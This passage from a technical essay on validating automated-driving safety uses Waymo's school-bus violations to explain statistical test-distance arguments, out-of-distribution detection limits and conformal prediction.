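NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident that clearly happened in a different way. In Austin on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on the opposite side of the road and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

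The software had behaved cautiously up to that point, so an engineer who tested only its first reaction would have recorded a pass. Waymo had handed the difficult question to a person, one of the measures in Clause 8, and the person got it wrong. An entry such as "car passes a stopped school bus" therefore describes a hazardous behaviour that several insufficiencies can cause, and it can still occur after developers fix one of them.

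Physical tests also cover only part of the class. In early December, the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Such a test can show how the software responds to different buses, but the January incident happened on a road with four through-lanes, where other drivers were ignoring the signals.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

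NHTSA's finding shows that the fix didn't end the violations, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, and the new inquiry began nearly a year after the fix was fully installed. If the rate of violations had stayed constant, about 85 per cent would have come after the fix, ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size. A bare majority would therefore be compatible with a large improvement. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether the original prediction problem returned.

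### Unknown to whom

While Waymo's engineers were looking for the cause in October, the cameras on Austin's school buses were already recording violations. Separately, a media report about a car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open its first investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That car had stopped for a bus, then driven around the front of it and past the children getting off. The incident happened on 22 September, the same day as the first event in Waymo's chronology, but the two descriptions differ enough that they may concern different buses.

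NHTSA had only this one report, but it knew that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so it concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. It thus inferred a group of hazardous encounters before it had identified the individual ones.

The Atlanta school district's own count, which Blad puts at nine violations since May 2025, begins three months before the release that Waymo blames. If any of the nine happened before that release, the cars already had another weakness around school buses, and the district had evidence of it before Waymo's chronology starts.

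Areas 1 to 4 therefore describe what a particular team knows at a particular time. An engineer at another company who reads Waymo's recall report learns about a scenario in which a car waiting for a bus wrongly decides that it is blocking the bus. If that company's cars have the same weakness, the scenario moves from the company's Area 3 to its Area 2. The cars remain as dangerous as before until somebody changes them or restricts their use. A company can also have a longer list of known hazards than its competitors simply because it looks harder.

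A company that reads another company's incident report mostly learns the abstract scenario. Waymo's recall report, for example, explains the mistaken reasoning but contains no recordings and few details of speed or road layout. To test its own software, the second company has to choose the parameters and their ranges itself, and it may find that the software fails under different conditions or not at all, as happened when the Tempe crash was simulated with Volvo's braking system.

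A shared dataset goes further, because another company can run its own network on the recordings immediately. Waymo and the Austin school district took a small step in this direction. In a statement reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described collecting data with the district on various light patterns and conditions. If several carmakers shared such recordings, each could discover failures it had never encountered on the road. But once they trained on the recordings, they would need new ones for testing, and any kind of bus missing from the shared dataset could be missing from all their training sets.

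## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has found

However much carmakers share, every fleet will face some hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Developers can't test these one by one, but they can estimate the total risk they pose. If test cars drive far enough in ordinary traffic, they meet unknown scenarios about as often as customers will, so the number of hazardous events is evidence about that risk.

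### From an acceptable risk to a driving distance

In ISO's terms, an acceptance criterion is the level of risk considered reasonable, for example one accident per X kilometres. A validation target is a measurable result that supports the claim that the system meets it, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. Developers have to find X and then work out Y.

Developers can justify a criterion for acceptable risk in several accepted ways, such as arguing that the new system is at least as safe as a comparable older one, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. The standard's worked example concerns an emergency-braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the example requires such braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions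 caused by human drivers. Developers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, the criterion is one false braking per 3 million kilometres. Developers can make the criterion stricter by adding a safety factor.

This comparison overstates the risk from false braking, because most false braking doesn't cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it also overstates the benefit of an emergency-braking system, because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision.

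To get from the criterion to a test distance, suppose that hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then

P(no events) = exp(−λn)

If the rate is high, a long event-free drive is unlikely. For a confidence level C, developers look for the rate at which the probability of an event-free drive is only 1 − C. They set exp(−λn) = 1 − C and solve for λ:

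λ = −ln(1 − C) / n

After n event-free kilometres, developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the event rate is below 3/n per kilometre, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. They therefore need 9 million event-free kilometres to show that the braking system meets a criterion of one event per 3 million kilometres.

According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Bayesian statistics makes that earlier belief explicit as a "prior" probability distribution, but engineers rarely have grounds for specifying a complete one.

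### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2016. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does no worse, its cars must drive

n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles, or about two months.

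Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, it would still average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 9 per cent chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that such a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. This would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

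The human rate used as a benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes may go unreported, so a robotaxi company that records every minor collision could look worse than human drivers when it isn't.

### What robotaxi mileage can show

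Kalra and Paddock had very little fleet data. From 2009 to 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury. If one person was hurt in each of those two, the rate was 154 injuries per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. But with only two events, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 556, so the cars' true rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to seven times it.

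In October 2025, NHTSA cited a figure of two million miles a week for Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. At that pace, Waymo's cars would cover 104 million miles a year, almost five times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet, and pass 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. At the rates for human drivers, a year of this driving would produce about 80 reported injuries but only one death.

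To show a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers, a fleet of this size would therefore need 161 million miles, or about a year and a half, for injuries, but more than a century for deaths. The comparison also depends on whether human drivers faced similar roads and traffic.

Companies can learn sooner from less serious events that happen more often. Waymo's 12 citations for passing school buses were evidence of a problem even though the company reported no collisions. But nobody knows exactly how many such violations correspond to one injured child, so a claim about deaths based on them has to assume that ratio.

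### Continuing after a failure

A single hazardous event ends a zero-event test. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers can't then extend the distance until the average looks acceptable, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system above the agreed level. They have to improve the system if the event is serious enough, then start a new test. They also have to decide how long the new test should be.

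Littlewood and Wright met this question while assessing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. ISO 21448 lists their paper, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), in its bibliography. The test had to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to repair the fault, and the regulator proposed repeating the same test as if the repaired software were new.

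This is less strict than it sounds, because it disregards the software's failure as well as its earlier successes. A team that keeps resubmitting bad software will eventually pass by luck, even if its repairs achieve nothing. An early failure may also indicate poor development, which is a reason to demand more from the next version.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep all the results. They start from a prior that treats every failure probability p as equally likely. After r failures in n demands, the probability of each value of p is proportional to

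pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

They then calculate the total number of demands required for each number of failures. In the table below, the "bound" rule requires a 99 per cent probability that p is below 1 in 1,000. The "prediction" rule requires about a 99 per cent probability that the next 46 demands all succeed.

| Failures so far | Total demands, bound rule | Total demands, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
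| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the bound rule, software that fails on its 1,000th demand must then complete another 5,635 without failure, more than in the original test, but software that fails on its 4,602nd needs only 2,033 more. Under the prediction rule, it would need 4,627 more even after failing on the 4,602nd, so a failure always makes the next test longer than the first.

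The rules diverge because the bound rule limits only the chance that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000. A longer test with more failures gives a more precise estimate, which can be closer to the limit and still satisfy the rule. The average estimate of p at the end of the test is about 0.2 in 1,000 with no failures and about 0.5 in 1,000 with nine. The prediction rule keeps the expected number of future failures roughly constant. Littlewood and Wright prefer it for safety-critical systems because users care about how the system will perform.

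For continuous operation, their bound rule gives the same numbers as classical statistics. For RAND's figure at 95 per cent confidence, the rule requires 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one, or 578 million with two.

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that it is not pessimistic enough if the repair introduces a new fault, because there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. They left this problem unsolved, and it matters much more when the repair consists of retraining a network.

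### Estimating the share of new causes

A count of events doesn't show whether developers already know what causes them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) cites the economist Dow's condition that probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known. Nobody knows that range for unknown triggering conditions.

Statisticians have a partial way round this, called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose test drivers record 400 problems, and 60 of them have causes that appear only once in the records. The estimated probability that the next problem will have a new cause is

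(causes seen once) / (all problems) = 60 / 400 = 15%

For 60 of the 400 recorded problems, the cause appears in none of the other 399. Each of those 60 would have surprised a team that had seen only the others, so it is reasonable to forecast a chance of about 15 per cent that the next problem will have a cause not yet in the records.

If the 400 problems occurred in 200,000 hours of driving, new causes should now produce about 60/200,000 = 0.0003 problems per hour, or one every 3,300 hours. About the same rate would remain if developers fixed every cause they had found without breaking anything else. The estimate is valid only if the next hours of driving resemble the earlier ones, and it covers all recorded problems, including those that could not have hurt anyone.

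The result also depends on how engineers sort the problems, so two teams with identical recordings could report quite different shares. If they list reflections from shop windows, wet roads and bus shelters separately, more causes will appear only once than if they record them all as "reflections". Sorting is especially difficult for a perception network, because the engineers may not know why it failed. Calling every unexplained failure a new cause would push the estimate up, while grouping them all under "unexplained" would push it down.

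### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is closely associated with the argument that a very large number of individually rare hazards could dominate the risk of automated driving. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Imagine two cars with the same total risk:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triggers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rate of each trigger per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
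| Total rate per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected events in 100,000 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Triggers found, on average | 6.3 | 10 |
| Rate left if developers fix all they find | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The chance of meeting a particular trigger at least once in 100,000 hours is 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 63 per cent for car A and 1 − exp(−0.01) ≈ 1 per cent for car B. Testers expect about ten events with either car, but fixing the triggers they find removes nearly two thirds of car A's risk and only a hundredth of car B's. They would have to drive car B for about 7 million hours to remove half of its risk this way.

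Developers can tell the two cars apart by looking for repeated causes. With car A, several of the ten events will probably share a cause, and the Good–Turing estimate will average around 37 per cent. With car B, almost every event has its own cause, and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. If each problem still has a new cause after years of testing, a heavy tail is a likely explanation, and fixing problems one at a time won't help much.

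Fixing triggers in a learned system may reduce risk more than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats every trigger as a separate defect. A thousand triggers may come from far fewer weaknesses in the network, as with the loading ramp and the ladder on the van. If each fix also removed 19 related triggers, fixing ten triggers would remove about 20 per cent of car B's risk instead of 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far a fix generalises. Developers can measure this only on related scenarios that they think to test, or by watching whether the overall rate of new problems falls.

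### Ways to drive fewer miles

Level 3 systems make the mileage problem harder, since the driver is no longer watching the road. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, suggested that a similar amount of test driving as for Level 2 "seems appropriate". Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt object that no test programme could cover the distance for higher levels if developers derived it in the same way as for Level 2. With funding from the supplier Continental, they assessed ten ways of reducing the distance and concluded that several were promising, but none could fully replace field testing.

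One method shortens testing by using the fact that most hazardous behaviour does no harm. Suppose another car is following closely in one in ten cases of false braking, and its driver fails to stop in one in five of those, so one false braking in 50 causes a collision. If the criterion is one collision per 3 million kilometres, the system may brake falsely once per 60,000 kilometres, and the required event-free test distance falls from 9 million kilometres to 180,000. But these proportions must hold for the system under test. If the software brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, where another car is nearly always close behind, the proportion of false brakings that cause a collision could be ten times higher.

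Developers can also break the hazardous behaviour itself into steps:

rate of false braking = rate of false collision predictions × share that cause braking

False predictions are much more common than false braking, so developers can measure their rate quickly. They can separately estimate the share that cause braking, perhaps by running the current software on recordings from an older car. Multiplying the two gives the rate of false braking, with at least 95 per cent confidence if each estimate has 97.5 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues warn that developers must first show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of false predictions as new driving would. They don't know of an established method for adjusting the result if the kinds differ.

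In theory, redundancy offers the largest reduction in testing. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 100 million encounters. Developers can support the figure for each sensor with about 30,000 error-free encounters, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million. However, if even one vehicle in a million is hard for both sensors to detect, the combination fails about 100 times as often as calculated. The short tests would almost certainly not reveal this, so the argument depends on analysing what the sensors have in common.

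In simulation, developers can make rare situations common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulation, each simulated failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (failures) p(x) / q(x)

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 real encounters but in half of the simulated ones. Each failure during hard braking has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 250 such failures and no others, the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/10,000, or one failure in 200,000 real encounters. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 encounters would probably have contained no failures.

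Importance sampling is mathematically sound, but it needs the right value of p(x), the probability of each scenario in the real world. If hard braking is three times as common as assumed, the true rate of failures from hard braking is three times the estimate. The method also speeds up the search only in situations that developers have chosen to make common, and the estimate leaves out conditions that the simulator never produces. It is therefore much better at measuring the risk from known conditions than at finding unknown ones.

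Simulation without reweighting has the same limitation, and the simulated images must also make the network fail where real images would. Betschinske and colleagues give virtual field testing their lowest rating for readiness. They also see serious threats to validity in choosing test routes with unusually many difficult situations, because the results must then be converted back to ordinary driving.

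### Whether the evidence survives retraining

All these calculations assume one fixed system with a constant failure rate, so on the strict view the mileage count must restart from zero whenever developers retrain the network. If a company released a new version every eight weeks, a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover 16 million miles per version. With no deaths in that distance, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate was below 18.7 per 100 million miles, which is about 17 times the human rate. On this view, no company that updates its software regularly could show that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

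Discarding the old evidence completely also seems unreasonable, because the new version usually has the same sensors, most of the same training data and the same engineers. Littlewood and Wright, in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, list experience with previous, similar systems among the kinds of evidence that assessors use, alongside testing and expert judgement. In their work on stopping rules, they argue that a team's failure with one system should lower expectations for its next, even if the team starts again from scratch. By the same reasoning, a good record with one version should raise expectations somewhat for the next.

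In a Bayesian assessment, the old version's record could inform the prior for the new one, but it is difficult to decide how much weight to give it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* develops a "conservative" form of Bayesian inference for autonomous vehicles, including for tests in which failures occur. Methods of this type let assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and then assume the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Assessors still need a basis for the 90 per cent figure.

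Comparing the two versions directly gives a firmer basis. Whenever the new version behaves dangerously, either the old version would have done so too or the danger is new. Therefore

new version's rate ≤ old version's rate + rate of newly introduced dangers

Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a death, so its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. The company replays 1 million miles of recordings through the new version, examines every changed decision and finds none that would have been fatal. This shows only that new fatal dangers arise fewer than 3 times per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Adding the two limits gives 303 per 100 million, so the old version's record barely affects the total. If the company replays all 100 million miles with the same result, the combined limit falls to 6 per 100 million, at 90 per cent confidence.

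Replaying recordings is much cheaper than starting the driving again. It works best for small updates, where most decisions stay the same and engineers can review the ones that change. But other road users in a recording don't react to the new version's decisions. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, engineers have to simulate or guess what the driver behind would have done.

A company can also cite the record of its development process. If 20 successive releases introduced no serious new danger, the company can apply the zero-event calculation, treating each release as one trial. The 95 per cent limit on the probability that the next release will introduce one is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. This record is useful but is weak evidence about any particular release, and it applies only if the next update is similar to the previous ones. It would be a poor guide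 to an update with a new network architecture or a new set of sensors.

None of these arguments rules out a bad update, so companies have good reason to install a new version on a few cars first. This limits the harm but slows detection. Under the earlier assumptions of 2,000 school-bus encounters a week across Waymo's fleet and one citation per 1,500 encounters, the faulty release would have had about a 6 per cent chance of leading to a citation in the first week if it had been on 5 per cent of the cars, compared with 74 per cent on the whole fleet.

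## Choosing a reference distribution

When a company tries a new version on a few cars first, the failure rate it measures belongs to the streets, hours and weather in which those cars drove. The same software could fail much more often in another city. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so chance enters only through the inputs it receives:

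failure probability = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

A failure probability depends on a reference distribution, which describes how often each input occurs. An ODD lists the allowed conditions but not their frequencies, so "rainfall up to 4 mm per hour" fits both a car in a desert and one that drives through drizzle all winter.

Developers work with several distributions, and a number that is correct for one may be badly wrong for another. Suppose a robotaxi company sorts its images into just two kinds, daytime and rainy nights:

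| Distribution | What it describes | Share of rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The images the network learned from, with extra examples of difficult conditions | 30% |
| Test | The images on which developers measured its errors | 1% |
| Deployment | What the cars encounter in service | 20% |
| Severity-weighted exposure | Deployment, with each situation weighted by the harm an error would do there | 56% |

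The last figure assumes that an error on a rainy night does, on average, five times as much harm as one during the day. Severity-weighted exposure is the closest of the four to an acceptance criterion because both concern harm, but it is the hardest to measure.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Aviation engineers have long divided an aircraft's permitted failure rate among its hardware components. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this to a neural network, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, a failure of the warning counts as minor, and the target is at most one per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis allowed missed signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halved that rate, assuming that an aircraft passes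 two signs on an average four-hour flight. The system may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Seven misses are therefore enough for a failure. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

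P(missed sign) = Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This probability reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A demanding target for the system has become a miss rate of one image in ten for the network, which sounds easy to meet.

The miss rate is an average over the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, meaning how often each image occurs together with what it really shows. Pai points out that nobody may know this distribution exactly, so developers have to estimate the miss rate from test images that they draw from a "representative" distribution. To have 99.9 per cent confidence that the measured rate is within ε = 0.012 of the true one, they need

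n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,400

independent images. The formula works whatever the distribution is, but the answer applies only to the distribution that supplied the images.

Independence is also hard to achieve, because 12 successive images show the same sign in the same light. Suppose the network misses 5 per cent of images in normal light and 55 per cent in strong glare, and one taxi operation in ten has glare. The average miss rate is 10 per cent, which meets the requirement. But in glare the network misses at least seven of the 12 images about half the time, so the system misses a sign in about 5 per cent of all taxi operations, more than 250 times the target.

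Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements. Developers must then verify those requirements, including the original target, on realistic sequences. This verification would reveal the glare problem, but by the zero-event calculation it requires about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign.

### Correcting for the wrong mix

Suppose the robotaxi company's network makes errors on 1 per cent of daytime images and 10 per cent of images from rainy nights. The overall error rates on the test set and in service are

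test: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%

deployment: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

The network is the same in both lines. Rainy nights account for 71 per cent of its errors in service and, if those errors are five times as harmful as the others, 93 per cent of the harm.

If the company knows both mixes, it can correct the test result with importance weights. A daytime image gets a weight of 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81, and one from a rainy night gets 0.20/0.01 = 20. The weighted error rate is then the correct 2.8 per cent.

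However, the result now depends heavily on a few images. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, roughly the number of images from the right distribution that would be equally informative. If the test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are from rainy nights, it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (9,900 × 0.81² + 100 × 20²) ≈ 2,150

Even this is optimistic, because most of the weighted errors come from the 100 rainy-night images. The 95 per cent margin on the estimate is about 1.2 percentage points either way, the same as for about 740 images from real service. It would have been better to plan the test set for this purpose, because the same total split into 5,700 daytime and 4,300 rainy-night images would reduce the margin to less than 0.3 points, slightly better than 10,000 random images from service.

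Weights can correct only the proportions of conditions in the test set. The rainy nights in it must still resemble those in service, and a condition missing from the test set can't be weighted, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero.

Rare conditions are a problem long before that point. Ten errors in 100 images are compatible with a true error rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. The company would also like to divide the rainy nights further, since a cyclist beside a lit shop window is a different problem from a pedestrian on an unlit road. If only five of the 100 images show a cyclist and the network gets all five right, its error rate on such images could still be as high as 45 per cent. Dividing the images more finely makes each group's average more meaningful, because the images in it are more alike, but leaves fewer images to calculate it from.

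### Likely images and familiar images

Researchers have tried to avoid such groups by training a generative model to learn the distribution of the images directly. The model assigns every possible image a probability density, often called its likelihood. A low density should then indicate an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from outside the distribution that produced the training data.

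This idea failed a simple test in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and each bit fewer doubles the density. The model therefore gave a typical picture of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

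Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other types of generative model, and with handwritten digits when the model had been trained on pictures of clothing. A model trained on house numbers instead did not rate the photographs as more likely than the house numbers. The simpler images got the higher density in each case.

Part of the explanation is that the point where a distribution's density is highest can be far from a typical sample. If 3,072 independent numbers each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, but a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from that point, and practically none comes close. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density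 is too low. In the paper's experiments, however, a Glow model trained on faces assigned photographs of animals and vehicles densities so similar to those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also addresses why the models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high densities. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a high density and hardly any probability if it is small enough. Suppose a model spreads 99.9 per cent of its probability over a line 10 units long and the other 0.1 per cent over a piece 0.001 units long. The density is about 0.1 on the long line and 1 on the short piece, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the short piece. Simple images vary in fewer ways and so can occupy a tiny volume. Kamkari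 and colleagues therefore accept an image only if it has a high density and nearby images under the model can vary in many ways. This method matched or improved on the best results with the same generative models.

A more basic objection applies even to a perfect model. Suppose pedestrians' distances d are uniformly distributed between 10 and 100 metres. If we instead describe the same pedestrians by their apparent height in the image, h = k/d for a constant k, the density of h is proportional to d², so pedestrians at 10 metres have a hundredth of the density of those at 100. A detector that flags low densities would treat the nearest pedestrians as anomalies, although only the variable used to describe them has changed.

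Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a suitable change in how the data are represented can rank the points by density in any order. Such a change can also make the density equal everywhere, so that neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can find any anomalies. Developers who use density therefore have to justify their choice of representation with knowledge from outside the model.

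Researchers are still working on repairs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several from 2019 and 2020, including corrections for image complexity, and criticises them for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) uses a method that examines the layers of a generative model separately. It reports that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar images better this way than fully trained ones do, so a closer fit to the training data doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

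### What familiar examples can't teach

Using the classifier itself instead of a generative model creates a different problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far each image's internal representation lay from those of the training images. This method scored a dog as less familiar than an image from the three known classes only 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. The training task had not required the network to represent the difference between a cat and a dog.

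Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under several sets of conditions, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, comes as close as desired to the best detector among those it can choose from. The algorithm must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a specified collection.

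If the collection includes all possible pairs of distributions, detection isn't learnable, because the two distributions in a pair may overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 10 per cent of familiar inputs and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If only 1 per cent of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts these images, since about 95 per cent of them are familiar. If 90 per cent of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best detector rejects them. A detector can't learn from the training examples which case applies.

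Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the same work, show that ruling out overlap isn't enough. Detection remains unlearnable if the available detectors meet three conditions:

- Their flexibility has a finite limit, as it does for typical networks of a fixed size.
- For every input, at least one of them would reject it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs they can accept as familiar.

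When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible one-megapixel colour images, a number with about seven million digits. In the simplest case, with a single familiar class, the detectors must also be able to represent almost any division of these images into familiar and unfamiliar, so the result offers little practical help.

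Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the detectors. But they show that detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects almost no familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a density that changes smoothly, within known limits.

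Whether such a gap exists depends on how developers measure distance. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor measure of how similar the scenes are, as with the data-driven ODD. The theorems do not rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds of unfamiliar input, and Fang and colleagues recommend designing different algorithms for different situations. A developer who claims that a detector recognises any unfamiliar input needs to state the assumption that makes this possible.

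### Drift and feedback

Even a correct reference distribution goes out of date. If rainy nights make up 5 per cent of the robotaxis' driving in July and 30 per cent in December, the error rate rises from 1.45 to 3.7 per cent. The cars could meet an annual target and still be too dangerous in December. Pai notes that a network's miss rate is constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable, so developers have to consider how long it will stay stable.

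A change in proportions is the easiest kind of drift to correct, because reweighting the test images is enough. If electric scooters appear on the streets after the company has collected its test images, no reweighting of those images can represent them. The correct label can also change while the image stays the same, for example when a city allows cars into a lane once reserved for buses. The company then has to relabel its old test images before reusing them.

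A car also affects its own inputs. If it leaves a large gap to the vehicle ahead, other drivers cut in more often, so it encounters more vehicles at close range. Recordings from human drivers show the road from the positions those drivers chose. If a network steers a little too far to the right, it receives images from a position that the recordings rarely include, and its next error may be larger.

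The effect can be severe. Suppose a network makes an error on one familiar image in 1,000, and a drive consists of 100 images. If errors don't affect later images, the expected number of errors per drive is 0.1. In the worst case, the first error takes the car into an unfamiliar position where the network gets every remaining image wrong. The expected number is then about 4.9, almost fifty times as many. A test on recorded images would give the same error rate in both cases.

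Deployment data depend partly on the system that collected them. Every retrained network that drives differently has a slightly different reference distribution, and developers can't fully sample it until that network drives, either on the road or in a simulator that responds to its decisions. Drivers also affect the data when they can choose where to switch a function on. If they avoid using it on difficult roads, its record will look better than it would if they used it everywhere in its ODD.

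### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a network's outputs without requiring developers to know the distribution. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Developers measure the size of its error on each of 999 labelled images that they kept out of training. If the 900th smallest error is 3 metres, they report every later estimate as a range of 3 metres either way. The range will contain the true distance with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

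To see why, add the error on a new image to the other 999. If all 1,000 errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds regardless of how the network works or what shape the distribution has. The threshold that Christensen and colleagues calculate for their data-driven ODD rests on the same reasoning.

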